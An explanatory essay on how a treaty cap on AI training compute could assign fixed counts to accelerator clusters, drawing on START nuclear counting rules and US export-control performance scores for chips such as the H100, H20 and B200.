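# Assigning fixed compute counts to AI accelerator clusters under a training cap

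## What a compute cap limits and two ways to count against it

A compute cap is a binding upper limit on the computation used to train an AI model, or on the hardware that could do the training. Several proposed international agreements on AI rely on one, because training the most capable models takes enormous amounts of computation and only a few firms can make the specialized chips that supply it. There are two ways to count against a cap. Inspectors can try to establish what each data center computed, or the rule can assign every type of chip, or every group of linked chips, a fixed number that counts against the limit whether or not the hardware is in use. The second method has precedents in nuclear arms control and can borrow its units from export-control law, but no published proposal seems to describe it in full.

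### The units

Accelerators are processors specialized for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. A cluster is a set of accelerators connected by links fast enough for all of them to work on one model. Accelerators do two jobs, training and inference. In training, the developer passes a large body of data through a model and adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. In inference, the finished model produces outputs for users.

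The unit of work in both jobs is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is the rate at which hardware does that work. Some authors write the rate as FLOPS, which can be confusing. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-review article, compares the FLOP used in a training run to the distance a car has traveled, which makes FLOP/s the speed. No cluster sustains its peak rate for long, because accelerators spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Utilization is the share of the peak rate that a workload achieves.

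An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so a thousand of them have a peak rate of about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses 50% of peak in its cost estimates. At that rate, the thousand chips would do about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a hundred days (8.64 million seconds). That is close to the 4 × 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that came near the frontier. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take the same chips about fifteen months.

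### Caps, thresholds and what belongs in the total

Most of the compute figures that governments have set so far are thresholds, above which a developer takes on duties such as reporting or testing. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump later revoked, and the EU's AI Act both set thresholds of this kind. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using them this way, as a filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny. A cap prohibits training above a set amount of compute, so it needs a much more accurate count. A sloppy estimate near a threshold leads to an unnecessary report, but near a cap it can lead to a legal training run being judged illegal, or the reverse.

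There is no agreed standard for counting training compute, so totals for the same model could differ greatly depending on the definition used. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, the long first phase in which a model learns from a broad dataset. They leave out test runs and later fine-tuning. The AI Act counts more, including the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, uses a still broader definition that counts every computation whose result could have changed the model's output. Under that rule, a small model's total includes the training compute of a larger model it learned from, and the count continues backward until it reaches a point where a human made a significant change. It excludes trial models that a person looked at and discarded.

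### Three things to limit

A cap can limit the FLOP used in a single training run. Of the available targets, this is the closest to what the cap's proponents worry about, because training compute is a rough proxy for what a model can do. It is also the least tangible, because the chips look the same after a run as they did before.

A cap can instead limit the FLOP/s of one cluster, which is a property of the equipment. This limits total compute indirectly, because a slower cluster needs longer to reach any given total.

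A cap can also limit the hardware that a company or country holds. Scher and colleagues, for example, would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents (the capacity of 16 H100s) together outside monitored facilities. This restricts where hardware may be kept more than how much of it a country may own. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes production quotas among its tools, and these would affect the total stock of hardware.

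Scher and colleagues forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. At 50% utilization, the hardware rule's threshold of 16 H100s, about $500,000 of equipment at 2025 prices, would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only two weeks to reach 10²². (These times are calculated from their numbers for 16-bit operations; 8-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 is twice as fast, would halve them.) The hardware rule therefore largely enforces the ban but does little to enforce the approval and monitoring requirements for smaller runs.

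### The caps on the table

In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements and their verification, and find that only four name compute limits. One is *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and its figures below come from that comparison. The other three rows follow the proposals' own wording, which in one case differs materially from the comparison. H100-equivalents are the rate divided by 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

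| Proposal | Training limit (FLOP) | Rate limit (FLOP/s) | Rate in H100-equivalents | What the numbers apply to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁹ | about 10,000 | Prohibition above these levels; licensing from 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁰ | about 100,000 | All compute behind any model output; the rate at which a system produces outputs |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | none | none | Single training runs; separately, at most 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities |
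| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | 10²⁰ | about 100,000 | Figures from other regulatory proposals, where crossing them triggers scrutiny |

The classification in the last row is uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten list 10²⁵ FLOP as a strict limit from Al Ramiah and colleagues, meaning that anything above it is forbidden. But in their section on thresholds, Al Ramiah and colleagues give 10²⁵ FLOP and 10²⁰ FLOP/s as examples of what regulatory proposals often cite, with higher scrutiny as the consequence. That wording describes a threshold, though the group may well have meant a strict limit, since Koopmanschap is an author of both papers.

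Aguirre's rate limit governs how fast a system may compute while producing outputs, so it is a limit on inference and may not cover a cluster that only trains. Miotti and colleagues' rate limit appears in the comparison only as a limit on processing speed. If it applies to training clusters, it makes their other limit nearly redundant, because a cluster at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and 50% utilization would take more than six years to accumulate 10²⁷ FLOP. At 10²⁰ FLOP/s and the same utilization, it would take under eight months.

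The strictest proposed training cap, 10²⁴ FLOP, is a thousandth of the loosest, 10²⁷. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) deliberately set theirs low, at 10²⁴, a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute. They argue that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and they think a limit set too high would do far more damage than one set too low. The same group's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a run at that limit would cost around a million dollars and adds that people could keep using larger models from before the agreement. Aguirre's 10²⁷ was more compute than anyone had used to train a model when he wrote. All of these caps are starting points, and Aguirre and MIRI both say explicitly that theirs can change. The pressure would mostly be to lower them, since better algorithms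 get the same capability from less compute.

### Measured use and attributed counts

To apply a government's compute cap by measured use, inspectors need evidence of what the accelerators did. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe the most ambitious version, in which each chip sits in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small supervising processor. The processor attaches a receipt to every intermediate result, recording how much computation went into it, and passes both to the next chip. An auditor could then trace a finished model back to its random starting point and sum the operations. Nobody can buy such hardware yet, and they estimate that it needs several more years of research. Firmware licenses could arrive within a year. These would stop a chip after a set number of FLOP until an authority renewed the license, but Al Ramiah and colleagues rate their resistance to tampering as low.

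Other proposals rely more on people. Aguirre would begin with good-faith quarterly estimates from the companies and require cryptographic proof only later. Scher and colleagues would initially give inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared workloads to check that the results match. Even with good meters, a developer can split one large run into many small ones that each stay under the limit, so someone has to notice that the small runs belong together.

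An attributed count needs less information because the rule fixes a number for each accelerator type or cluster. The inspector has to establish only which accelerators exist and how they are connected. No one has to read logs, find out what the machines were doing, or decide whether a discarded experiment belongs in the total, because the number covers everything the hardware could have done in the period.

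Some proposals that otherwise rely on measurement already include parts of this approach. Aguirre suggests that for a model serving users at a steady pace, the compute rate is approximately the full speed of the cluster it runs on, which is effectively an attributed count. Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss "fixed sets", groups of chips that can communicate quickly only among themselves, and would check them by inspecting cables and sealing equipment against rearrangement. Aguirre describes a hardware version, in which each chip holds a list of the chips it may communicate with. Both are meant to restrict clusters, but the same inspections would also provide the facts that a count requires.

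The connections are the weaker part of that evidence. Al Ramiah and colleagues themselves cite work at Google DeepMind in which training across distant groups of chips achieved similar results with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously needed. If slow links are enough, the boundary of a "cluster" depends on how the term is defined, and two clusters listed separately in an inventory may work as one.

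### A cluster that stands idle for half the year

The two methods come apart when hardware goes unused. Take a cluster of 10,000 H100s, with a peak rate of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, that trains models from January to June at 50% utilization and then stands idle until the end of December. (The numbers are an illustration and come from no proposal.)

| Method | Calculation | FLOP for the year |
|---|---|---|
| Measured use | Half the peak rate for half a year | about 8 × 10²⁵ |
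| Attributed count, 50% utilization assumed | Half the peak rate for a full year | about 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Attributed count at peak | Full peak rate for a full year | about 3.2 × 10²⁶ |

The attributed count is two to four times the computation the machines performed, which is unfair to this owner. But if the cluster was secretly training a model during the supposedly idle half-year, measured use would be half the true figure unless the meters or inspectors caught it. The attributed count would not change. Under it, an owner gains nothing by falsifying a log but can gain by hiding accelerators or a link between two clusters.

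Because a fixed count includes idle hardware in full, it also gives owners no credit for computing less. They may as well run everything at full capacity, even though the rule is meant to limit computation.

How much the overcount matters depends on the cap. Under Miotti and colleagues' or Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, counting the racks is enough. This cluster is below the cap for the year on any of the three lines, since even at peak it could not have produced a forbidden model from that year's work. Under Scher and colleagues' cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the attributed count is at least 160 times the cap, but an inspector can learn almost nothing from that, because the compute could have gone to one enormous run, thousands of small permitted ones, or no training at all. Inference for a popular model can, over time, use several orders of magnitude more compute than its training did, according to *The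 Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, so treating every chip as a training chip overcounts most for companies that mainly serve customers. An attributed count is an upper bound, so it settles the matter only when it falls below the cap. Otherwise, the choice is between requiring smaller clusters and inspecting the workloads.

### Why the choice is live

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, counts over 1,300 signatories. The letter does not specify what the tools should limit, and later proposals differ on this.

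The AI Futures Project, a group known for its AI forecasts, wrote *How to pace the US frontier* within about a week of the letter. The paper lists several domestic options, from easiest to hardest. The government could order a temporary pause, after which companies would have to spend fixed shares of their compute on outside customers and on safety research. Companies could instead use only models at least nine months old to automate their own research. The hardest option is a limit on risk itself, such as 1% existential risk per company per month, as judged by independent assessors. The Institute for Progress considers the word "pacing" vague. It would rather identify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and, once a company passes a set level, give it incentives to move staff and compute elsewhere.

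Neither group proposes a cap on total FLOP, and an inventory of chips could not enforce most of what they want. An inventory does not show whether an accelerator is serving a customer, testing a safety method or helping to design its successor, so the AI Futures Project would place auditors inside the companies with the access of a trusted employee. It is much harder to imagine rival states giving each other that kind of access, so the Institute for Progress wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. It also recommends that government and industry build one fully verifiable data center to show that the technology works.

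## How nuclear treaties assigned warhead numbers to missiles and bombers

The closest precedent for an attributed count is START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1991. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads on long-range missiles and bombers. The negotiators agreed on a number of warheads for each type of missile, and every missile of that type counted as that many, whatever it carried, so nobody had to count every warhead. They gave bombers fixed numbers too, mostly well below what a bomber could carry. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, switched to counting the actual warheads on missiles but kept a fixed number for each bomber.

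### One number for each missile type

A long-range missile can carry several warheads, each inside its own reentry vehicle, the shell that protects it on the way down. A satellite can photograph a silo but cannot show how many reentry vehicles are on the missile inside. The START I negotiators therefore assigned a fixed number of warheads to each missile type. Article III of the treaty, the US State Department's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, refers to a database that lists this number for each of the eighteen existing types, six American and twelve Soviet. The Soviet Union's 308 heavy missiles, its largest, counted as ten warheads each, or 3,080 in total, and it had seven years to get down to 154 missiles and 1,540 warheads.

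According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, a "warhead" in START I is a unit of account, while the physical objects are reentry vehicles. A missile could carry fewer reentry vehicles than the number of warheads assigned to it, but never more. A silo counted as holding a missile even after its owner removed the missile. An idle cluster would likewise still count toward a training cap.

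Negotiators could not list missiles that did not exist yet, so they needed a rule for new types. Each new type counted for the largest number of reentry vehicles that its owner had put on it in a flight test. An owner could have evaded this rule by testing a missile with two reentry vehicles and later loading it with eight, so the negotiators added two provisions. First, if a missile in a test made the motions of releasing a reentry vehicle without releasing one, that still counted as one. Second, most new types had a minimum count, set by what the negotiators called the 40 percent rule. The minimum was 40% of the missile's throw-weight (roughly, the weight it can send toward a target) divided by the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on that type, rounded down. For a missile with a throw-weight of 1,100 kilograms and reentry vehicles of 100 kilograms, the result is 4.4, so it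 had to count for at least four warheads.

The floor was based on physics, but the two sides negotiated the 40% figure. Modern missiles use about half their throw-weight for reentry vehicles, but some Soviet designs were less efficient, and Moscow did not want its missiles to be counted as carrying warheads they could not lift. For fundamentally new designs, the two sides had to agree case by case whether the floor applied at all.

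### Lowering a number

A party could ask for a lower number, and the Soviet Union did so before the treaty was signed. In 1987 the two governments had listed the SS-N-18, a Soviet submarine missile, at seven warheads. In 1990 the Soviet Union announced that it had cut every SS-N-18 to three and had destroyed the platforms built to hold seven. It got the lower number, but the four warheads removed from each missile counted against a quota for such reductions.

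That quota was 1,250 warheads of reductions per side at any one time. The United States could use it for the Minuteman III, a land-based missile, and for two other existing types. The Soviet Union could use it for the SS-N-18 and two others. On those other types the conditions were tight:

- The reductions could not exceed 500 warheads in total, or four on any one missile.
- If a missile lost more than two warheads, its owner had to destroy the platform that held them and fit a new one.
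- Land-based missiles of the same type but with different numbers could not share a base, and submarine missiles with different numbers could not share an ocean.
- A party that lowered a number could not then deploy a new type of land-based missile with a number above the lowest it had claimed for an existing one. The same went for submarine missiles.

No party could ever raise a number, and heavy missiles could not have theirs lowered at all.

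These rules are meant to stop a country from taking credit for removing warheads and then putting them back in a crisis. The rule about bases is the cleverest, because an inspector who arrives at a base knows which number applies to any missile there. The rule about platforms is weaker than it looks, because the treaty does not define a platform, each side decided for itself what to destroy, and there was no procedure for verifying the destruction. Countries kept to a lowered number because an inspector might ask to see the missile. START II, a follow-up treaty that never took effect, would have let countries lower the numbers on more missiles. An analysis from the Federation of American Scientists lists 105 of Russia's 170 SS-19 missiles among those whose numbers Russia could have lowered under it.

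### Ten missiles a year

Inspectors opened a few missiles to confirm that none carried more than the number of warheads assigned to it. START I's *Inspection Protocol* allowed each side ten of these inspections a year, with at most two at the same base and one missile per inspection. This was a very small sample, since each side had more than 2,200 missiles and bombers when the negotiators drew up the database.

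Surprise made up for some of that. The inspecting team flew to an agreed point of entry and only then named the base it wanted to see. Within an hour the host had to freeze the base, which meant it could not open closed silos, remove missiles, start work on their front sections or move submarines out of the area. It had nine hours to bring the team to the base, where the team leader picked one missile from a map. The host then had up to eight hours to take the inspectors to a silo, or three to a submarine. Under the *Procedures for Reentry Vehicle Inspections*, an annex to the protocol, the host could prepare the front of the missile for viewing at a site of its own choosing. It had to demonstrate that the missile carried no more reentry vehicles than its assigned number.

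The team could also pick one launcher that the host had declared empty. If it held a missile, the inspectors could examine that missile too, without using up their quota.

Other visits checked the inventory. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* lists a yearly quota of fifteen inspections to confirm declared numbers and types of equipment and to investigate suspect sites, plus three for facilities that a party claimed to have closed. With the ten missile checks, the total is 28 short-notice inspections a year. An attributed count for accelerators would depend mainly on the inventory checks. Missiles need their own checks because some can hold more reentry vehicles than their assigned number. An unmodified chip cannot run faster than its peak rate, so a count set at that rate needs no equivalent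 check. A lower count would need one, because the hardware could then exceed it.

### The bomber discount

The counting rules were much more generous for bombers. The United States could equip a heavy bomber for up to 20 long-range nuclear cruise missiles, but each of its first 150 such bombers counted as only ten warheads. The Soviet Union could equip a heavy bomber for up to 16, and each of its first 180 counted as eight. Each additional bomber counted as one warhead for every cruise missile it was equipped to carry. A nuclear bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could hold.

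The discount left 1,500 American weapons uncounted (ten on each of 150 bombers) and 1,440 Soviet weapons (eight on each of 180). The Federation of American Scientists gives the same totals and notes that they are roughly equal, which presumably made the discount easier to accept. The stricter rule above 150 bombers was a concession to the Soviet Union, which still worried about the undercount.

This error was deliberate. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule* (2010) quotes the arms-control expert Steven Pifer, who traces a preference for bombers through some 40 years of American policy. Bombers take hours to reach their targets and can turn around on the way, so they are poorly suited to a surprise attack. The negotiators were therefore happy for both sides to keep more of their weapons on bombers. A fixed number can express a policy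 as well as an estimate, and readers of a table of such numbers should check which they are reading.

The discount also simplified inspection. At bases for bombers with long-range cruise missiles, inspectors checked that no bomber was equipped to carry more than the maximum, and the number of weapons in storage did not affect the count. At bases for other bombers, inspectors could search the weapons storage areas, but only to confirm that they held no long-range nuclear cruise missiles.

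### New START and the storage bunkers

New START set a limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. The total was the actual number of warheads on deployed missiles plus one for each deployed heavy bomber (Congressional Research Service, *The New START Treaty*, 2018).

| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Warhead limit per side | 6,000 | 1,550 |
| Each missile counts for | The number assigned to its type | The warheads actually on it |
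| Each bomber with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counts for | 10 (US) or 8 (Soviet), up to a threshold | 1 |
| Any other nuclear bomber counts for | 1 | 1 |
| Short-notice inspections per year | 28 | 18 |

Missiles were counted exactly and bombers crudely because Russia would not accept a count of real bomber weapons. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists reported in 2010, citing US officials, that Washington had wanted such a count, but the weapons normally sit in bunkers at the base and Russia refused to let inspectors into them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation agrees that Russia refused but is less sure why. Russia may not have wanted inspectors at its bomber bases at all, or it may have held to its earlier position that weapons in storage were not deployed.

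Kristensen calculated that the rule would have counted about 1,650 of the roughly 2,100 strategic warheads the United States deployed at the time, and about 1,740 of Russia's roughly 2,600. It would have left out about 450 American and 860 Russian warheads, roughly a fifth of the American force and a third of the Russian one. Russia's Engels air base, with 36 bombers and possibly hundreds of weapons, would have counted as having 36 warheads.

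Whether this was an error depends on what "deployed" means. Neither country normally kept weapons loaded on its bombers, so on a strict reading even one per bomber was too many, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out. Kristensen counted the weapons at the bases, which seems more useful because crews could load them fairly quickly.

With a fixed number, neither side had to let inspectors count the weapons in its bunkers, and both accepted a total they knew to be wrong. The size and direction of the error depended on which number they chose. Kristensen asked why, if an arbitrary number was unavoidable, the negotiators had picked one warhead per bomber instead of ten, or twelve, which was about the average load and would have required no more access to the bunkers.

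A low number also gives countries a reason to keep more of whatever it undercounts. The 2002 Moscow Treaty, which came between the two START agreements, had no such discount, and the United States counted weapons stored at its bomber bases against the limit. Over about five years, it moved large numbers of them to central storage. New START removed the incentive to do this, because a base with 22 bombers counted as 22 warheads however many weapons it stored. The room saved under the limit could go to more warheads on missiles, which are faster and more dangerous than bombers. This was the opposite of the bomber discount's original purpose. How far either side exploited this is less clear. Kristensen thought that Russia probably would not, because its older missiles were due to retire.

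Critics emphasized this gap. The New Paradigms Forum's *The "New START" Agreement* argued that a country already at the low end of the Moscow Treaty's range would have to remove only 150 weapons, under 9%, and might not have to remove any because of the bomber rule.

### The inspection record

New START allowed 18 inspections a year, down from 28 under START I, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* notes that ten of the 18 combined an inventory check with a look inside a missile. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation therefore treats the 18 as equal to 28, and adds that they had to cover only 35 sites, down from 70. It quotes Admiral Mullen, then the top US military officer, as saying that there were almost twice as many inspections per facility as before. That is true only if each combined visit counts as two inspections. If each visit counts as one,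 the rate rose from 0.4 per site per year to about 0.5.

The visits were also meant to deter cheating. Edward Warner, who represented the US Defense Secretary at the negotiations, told the Senate that each side would know the other had "a significant capability to uncover discrepancies", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* was much more critical and found that only two of START I's verification provisions had survived more or less intact.

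The two sides carried out 328 inspections under New START. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Inspections depended on both governments' willingness to keep admitting each other's officers, which no counting rule can guarantee. The counting rules themselves had not failed technically.

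### Does the comparison with chips hold?

Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concludes that, with the right preparation, verifying an agreement on AI development that relies on thousands of specialized chips would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have solved. That preparation is substantial. It includes affordable ways of checking hardware without exposing secrets, and an early, incomplete inspection system whose gaps governments could close quickly once they had the will. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), by contrast, consider it a category error to apply count-and-cap logic to a general-purpose technology.

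This is a strong objection. A missile in its silo earns nothing, so the Soviet Union lost no income by scrapping half its heavy missiles. An accelerator earns money whenever a customer uses it, so each unit of overcounting costs its owner money. If the rule counts two to four times the computation a company performed, as in the example of the cluster that stands idle for half the year, the company may have to give up real business to stay under the cap. Lobbying over each number will probably be fiercer than any over the 40 percent rule. The lost income makes a cap more expensive and is a reason to set the numbers carefully, but it does not make chips harder to count.

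A nuclear warhead has one use, while the same accelerator can run a translation app and later train a prohibited model. START I offers a partial answer, because bombers also have more than one use. A bomber converted to carry only conventional weapons counted for no warheads, but it had to be kept at a separate base and look different from a nuclear bomber, either to satellites or to an on-site inspector. Its owner could not convert it back, and each side could have no more than 75 such bombers, with training aircraft and former bombers counted toward that limit. To move a bomber to a less dangerous category, a country had to follow set procedures and give the other side a chance to inspect the result. Where the treaty allowed a move to a more dangerous category, the country only had to notify the other side, because nobody gains by overstating their own forces.

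So arms control has handled equipment whose danger depends on its configuration, but not equipment whose danger depends on software. Converting a bomber takes time in a hangar and leaves visible traces, while an operator can change what an accelerator is doing in minutes without altering the hardware. A lower count for harmless use is therefore credible only if something physical prevents the harmful use. Dodge and Hochberg's objection seems close to decisive against a cap on a country's whole stock of chips, which would mostly be serving customers. It is much weaker against a limit on the size of a single linked cluster, because the owner could still use the chips for anything a smaller cluster can do.

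Chips, unlike missiles, can also be combined into a larger unit, so ten thousand accelerators on one fast network are very different from ten thousand in separate buildings. The nearest parallel in START I is the treatment of mobile missiles, which their owner could drive around and hide. Each missile carried a unique identifier, monitors watched the gates of the assembly plants, and missiles at base had to stay in small restricted areas with at most ten road-mobile launchers in each. A training cap could reasonably adapt these rules by giving chips serial numbers and sealing them in groups. This approach fails where clusters can train together over slow, ordinary connections, because an owner can then regroup the chips without moving them.

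A more practical difficulty is the number of items to count. In 1990 the two superpowers had 4,746 long-range missiles and bombers between them, fewer than half the number of chips in a single cluster of 10,000 H100s. New types of chip also appear far more often than new types of missile, so the table would need frequent revision. Both problems look manageable, since inspectors can count racks or whole clusters, and chips, unlike missiles, come with published specifications.

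The more worrying difference is that much of the nuclear count never needed an inspector. Silos and bombers are large and sit outdoors, and START I forbade each side to interfere with the other's satellites. In 2010 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation wrote that even without access to the bunkers, the United States would still be able to track the number of Russian bombers. Satellite images can reveal a large data center, but not how many accelerators are inside or how they are connected. If a government lost access to another country's data centers, as the United States lost access to Russian bases in 2020, it could still count much less than the United States could.

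## Choosing the number for each type of accelerator

US export law has a formula that turns an accelerator's published specifications into one number, and it is a good starting point for a training cap. But officials wrote the formula to decide which chips need an export license, and Nvidia designed at least one well-known chip to score low on it.

### From a data sheet to a number

The formula gives a chip's total processing performance, or TPP. This is the chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 gives 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the calculation is:

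989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP

The H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so multiplying its speed by the bit length gives almost exactly the same result for both. Without that multiplication, a maker could double a chip's score by halving the length of the numbers.

The result depends on counting conventions. The basic step in AI arithmetic, multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total, could count as one operation or two. Export law follows the industry and counts two. Makers also advertise a doubled rate for data in which half the entries are zero, because the chip can skip those. Export law ignores that rate, and using it by mistake would give about 31,700 TPP for the H100. A treaty would also need a separate entry for each version of a product. For example, Nvidia also sells the H100 as a plug-in card with a lower peak of 756 trillion operations per second,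 or about 12,100 TPP.

One H100-equivalent is therefore 15,824 TPP, and the limit of 16 that Scher and colleagues set for unmonitored hardware is about 253,000 TPP. Two standard servers with eight H100s each exactly reach the limit. A single server with eight B200s, from Nvidia's next generation, exceeds it, at about 18 H100-equivalents.

The table gives the makers' advertised figures for seven widely used accelerators, with the last two columns calculated from them. Huawei publishes less than the others, so its row is approximate.

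| Accelerator | 16-bit rate (trillion per second) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 80 | 3.35 | 15,824 | 1 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 141 | 4.8 | 15,824 | 1 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 96 | 4.0 | 2,368 | 0.15 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 180 | 8.0 | 36,000 | 2.3 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 256 | 6.0 | about 20,900 | 1.3 |
| Google TPU v6e (Trillium) | 918 | 32 | 1.6 | about 14,700 | 0.93 |
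| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 750 | 128 | 3.2 | about 12,000 | 0.76 |

### Memory

TPP doesn't account for memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its own memory. The H200 has 76% more memory and 43% more bandwidth than the H100 but the same TPP, so TechCrunch treats the two as interchangeable in an estimate reported in UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers*.

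The H20 is a more extreme case. It counts as 0.15 of an H100 but reads memory about 20% faster, so it can generate text at least as quickly when serving few users at once. To generate text with a trained model, a chip has to read the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusted) from memory repeatedly. The arithmetic often has to wait for those reads, so bandwidth matters more than TPP for this work.

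Better memory only brings a chip closer to its peak rate, so a training cap that counts chips at their peak already allows for it. If the rule instead assumes that chips achieve some fraction of their peak, such as 50%, a chip with unusually good memory could do more computation than its assigned number allows.

A low count for the H20 could still understate what a developer can achieve with it. Developers train reasoning models partly by having them generate many long trial answers and reinforcing the ones that work. The H20 is good at generating these answers, so a cluster of H20s might contribute more to such a model than a cluster of H100s with the same TPP, even though it performs no more operations.

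### Precision

The more serious problem is precision, the number of bits a chip uses for each number. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but rounding coarser. All the proposed training caps are in FLOP, so TPP must be converted to FLOP by dividing it by a bit length, which someone has to choose.

For a B200 running at its peak for a hundred days, the choice makes a factor of four:

| Arithmetic | Rate (trillion per second) | FLOP in 100 days |
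|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2,250 | 1.9 × 10²² |
| 8-bit | 4,500 | 3.9 × 10²² |
| 4-bit | 9,000 | 7.8 × 10²² |

Every row has the same chip, with a TPP of 36,000. The rows differ in whether developers can train a good model with lower-precision numbers, which they have been getting better at doing. In 2024 Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model in 16-bit arithmetic. At the end of that year, DeepSeek released V3, which it had trained with most of the heavy arithmetic in 8 bits. Both companies used Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, which had supported 8-bit arithmetic from the start.

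A cap therefore has to specify how much a short operation counts. If every operation counts in full, the safe choice is to assume that each chip uses its fastest format. B200s used for 16-bit training would then count at four times their actual peak in that format. If operations count in proportion to their length, as in TPP, the owner of those chips is treated fairly, but a developer who gets 4-bit training to work can do four times as many operations under the same cap as in 16 bits. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic when they estimate what a training run costs, which is a reasonable middle value for now. I don't expect it to stay reasonable for long, so a treaty should state the bit length it assumes and set a date to review it.

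### Chips designed to fit the rule

Nvidia has redesigned its products around this formula more than once. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted chips that both scored at least 4,800, on a measure calculated much like today's TPP, and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100, then Nvidia's most common AI chip, scored 4,992 and had a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. In November Nvidia introduced the A800 for China, an A100 with its link speed cut to 400. The H800, an H100 with slower links, followed in early 2023. Both kept their full arithmetic speed, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s.

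The department closed this gap a year later. Companies had complained that only a handful of experts could understand the 2022 rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, revised the tests with its technical advisory committees. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the bureau's new rule, simplified the calculation, dropped the test for links and added a test for performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters. The density test stops a maker from splitting one powerful chip into several small ones that each stay under the limit.

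The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) restates the thresholds. The strictest controls start at a TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 if the density is at least 5.92. Milder controls start at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or at 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Within weeks of the 2023 rule, news reports described a new Nvidia chip for China, the H20. Its TPP of 2,368 is just below the 2,400 threshold, and its density of about 2.9 is just below 3.2.

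In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a license after all, this time because of its memory bandwidth and links. It relented that summer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then made it possible to export faster chips to China if their TPP is under 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule names the H200 and the MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes per second, both just under the limits, so officials seem to have chosen the limits to include it.

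Much of this maneuvering happened because a chip just above the threshold needs a license and one just below it does not. A cap that adds up TPP has no such jump, because each chip adds its own TPP to the total, which is 2,368 for an H20. The cap needs to include small chips, or owners will buy a great many of them. Chipmakers would still have a reason to improve whatever the formula ignores, such as memory and the links between chips.

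### Three ways to repair the score

One remedy is to score each chip at every precision it supports and use the highest result, as US export law does. This changes little for most chips, since their TPP is about the same at each precision. Nvidia's B300 is an exception. It is about as fast as the B200 in 16-bit arithmetic but 50% faster in 4-bit, so its TPP is about 50% higher. A B300 owner who trains only in 16-bit would have a higher count without a matching gain in speed. But the rule stops chipmakers from hiding capacity in a format that the table left out.

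Another option is a composite score that combines arithmetic with memory or links. Adjusted peak performance, an older US export measure for computers, is a precedent. It multiplied each processor's peak rate in 64-bit arithmetic by a weight of 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for others. The weights reflected how much of their peak rate the machines achieved in practice.

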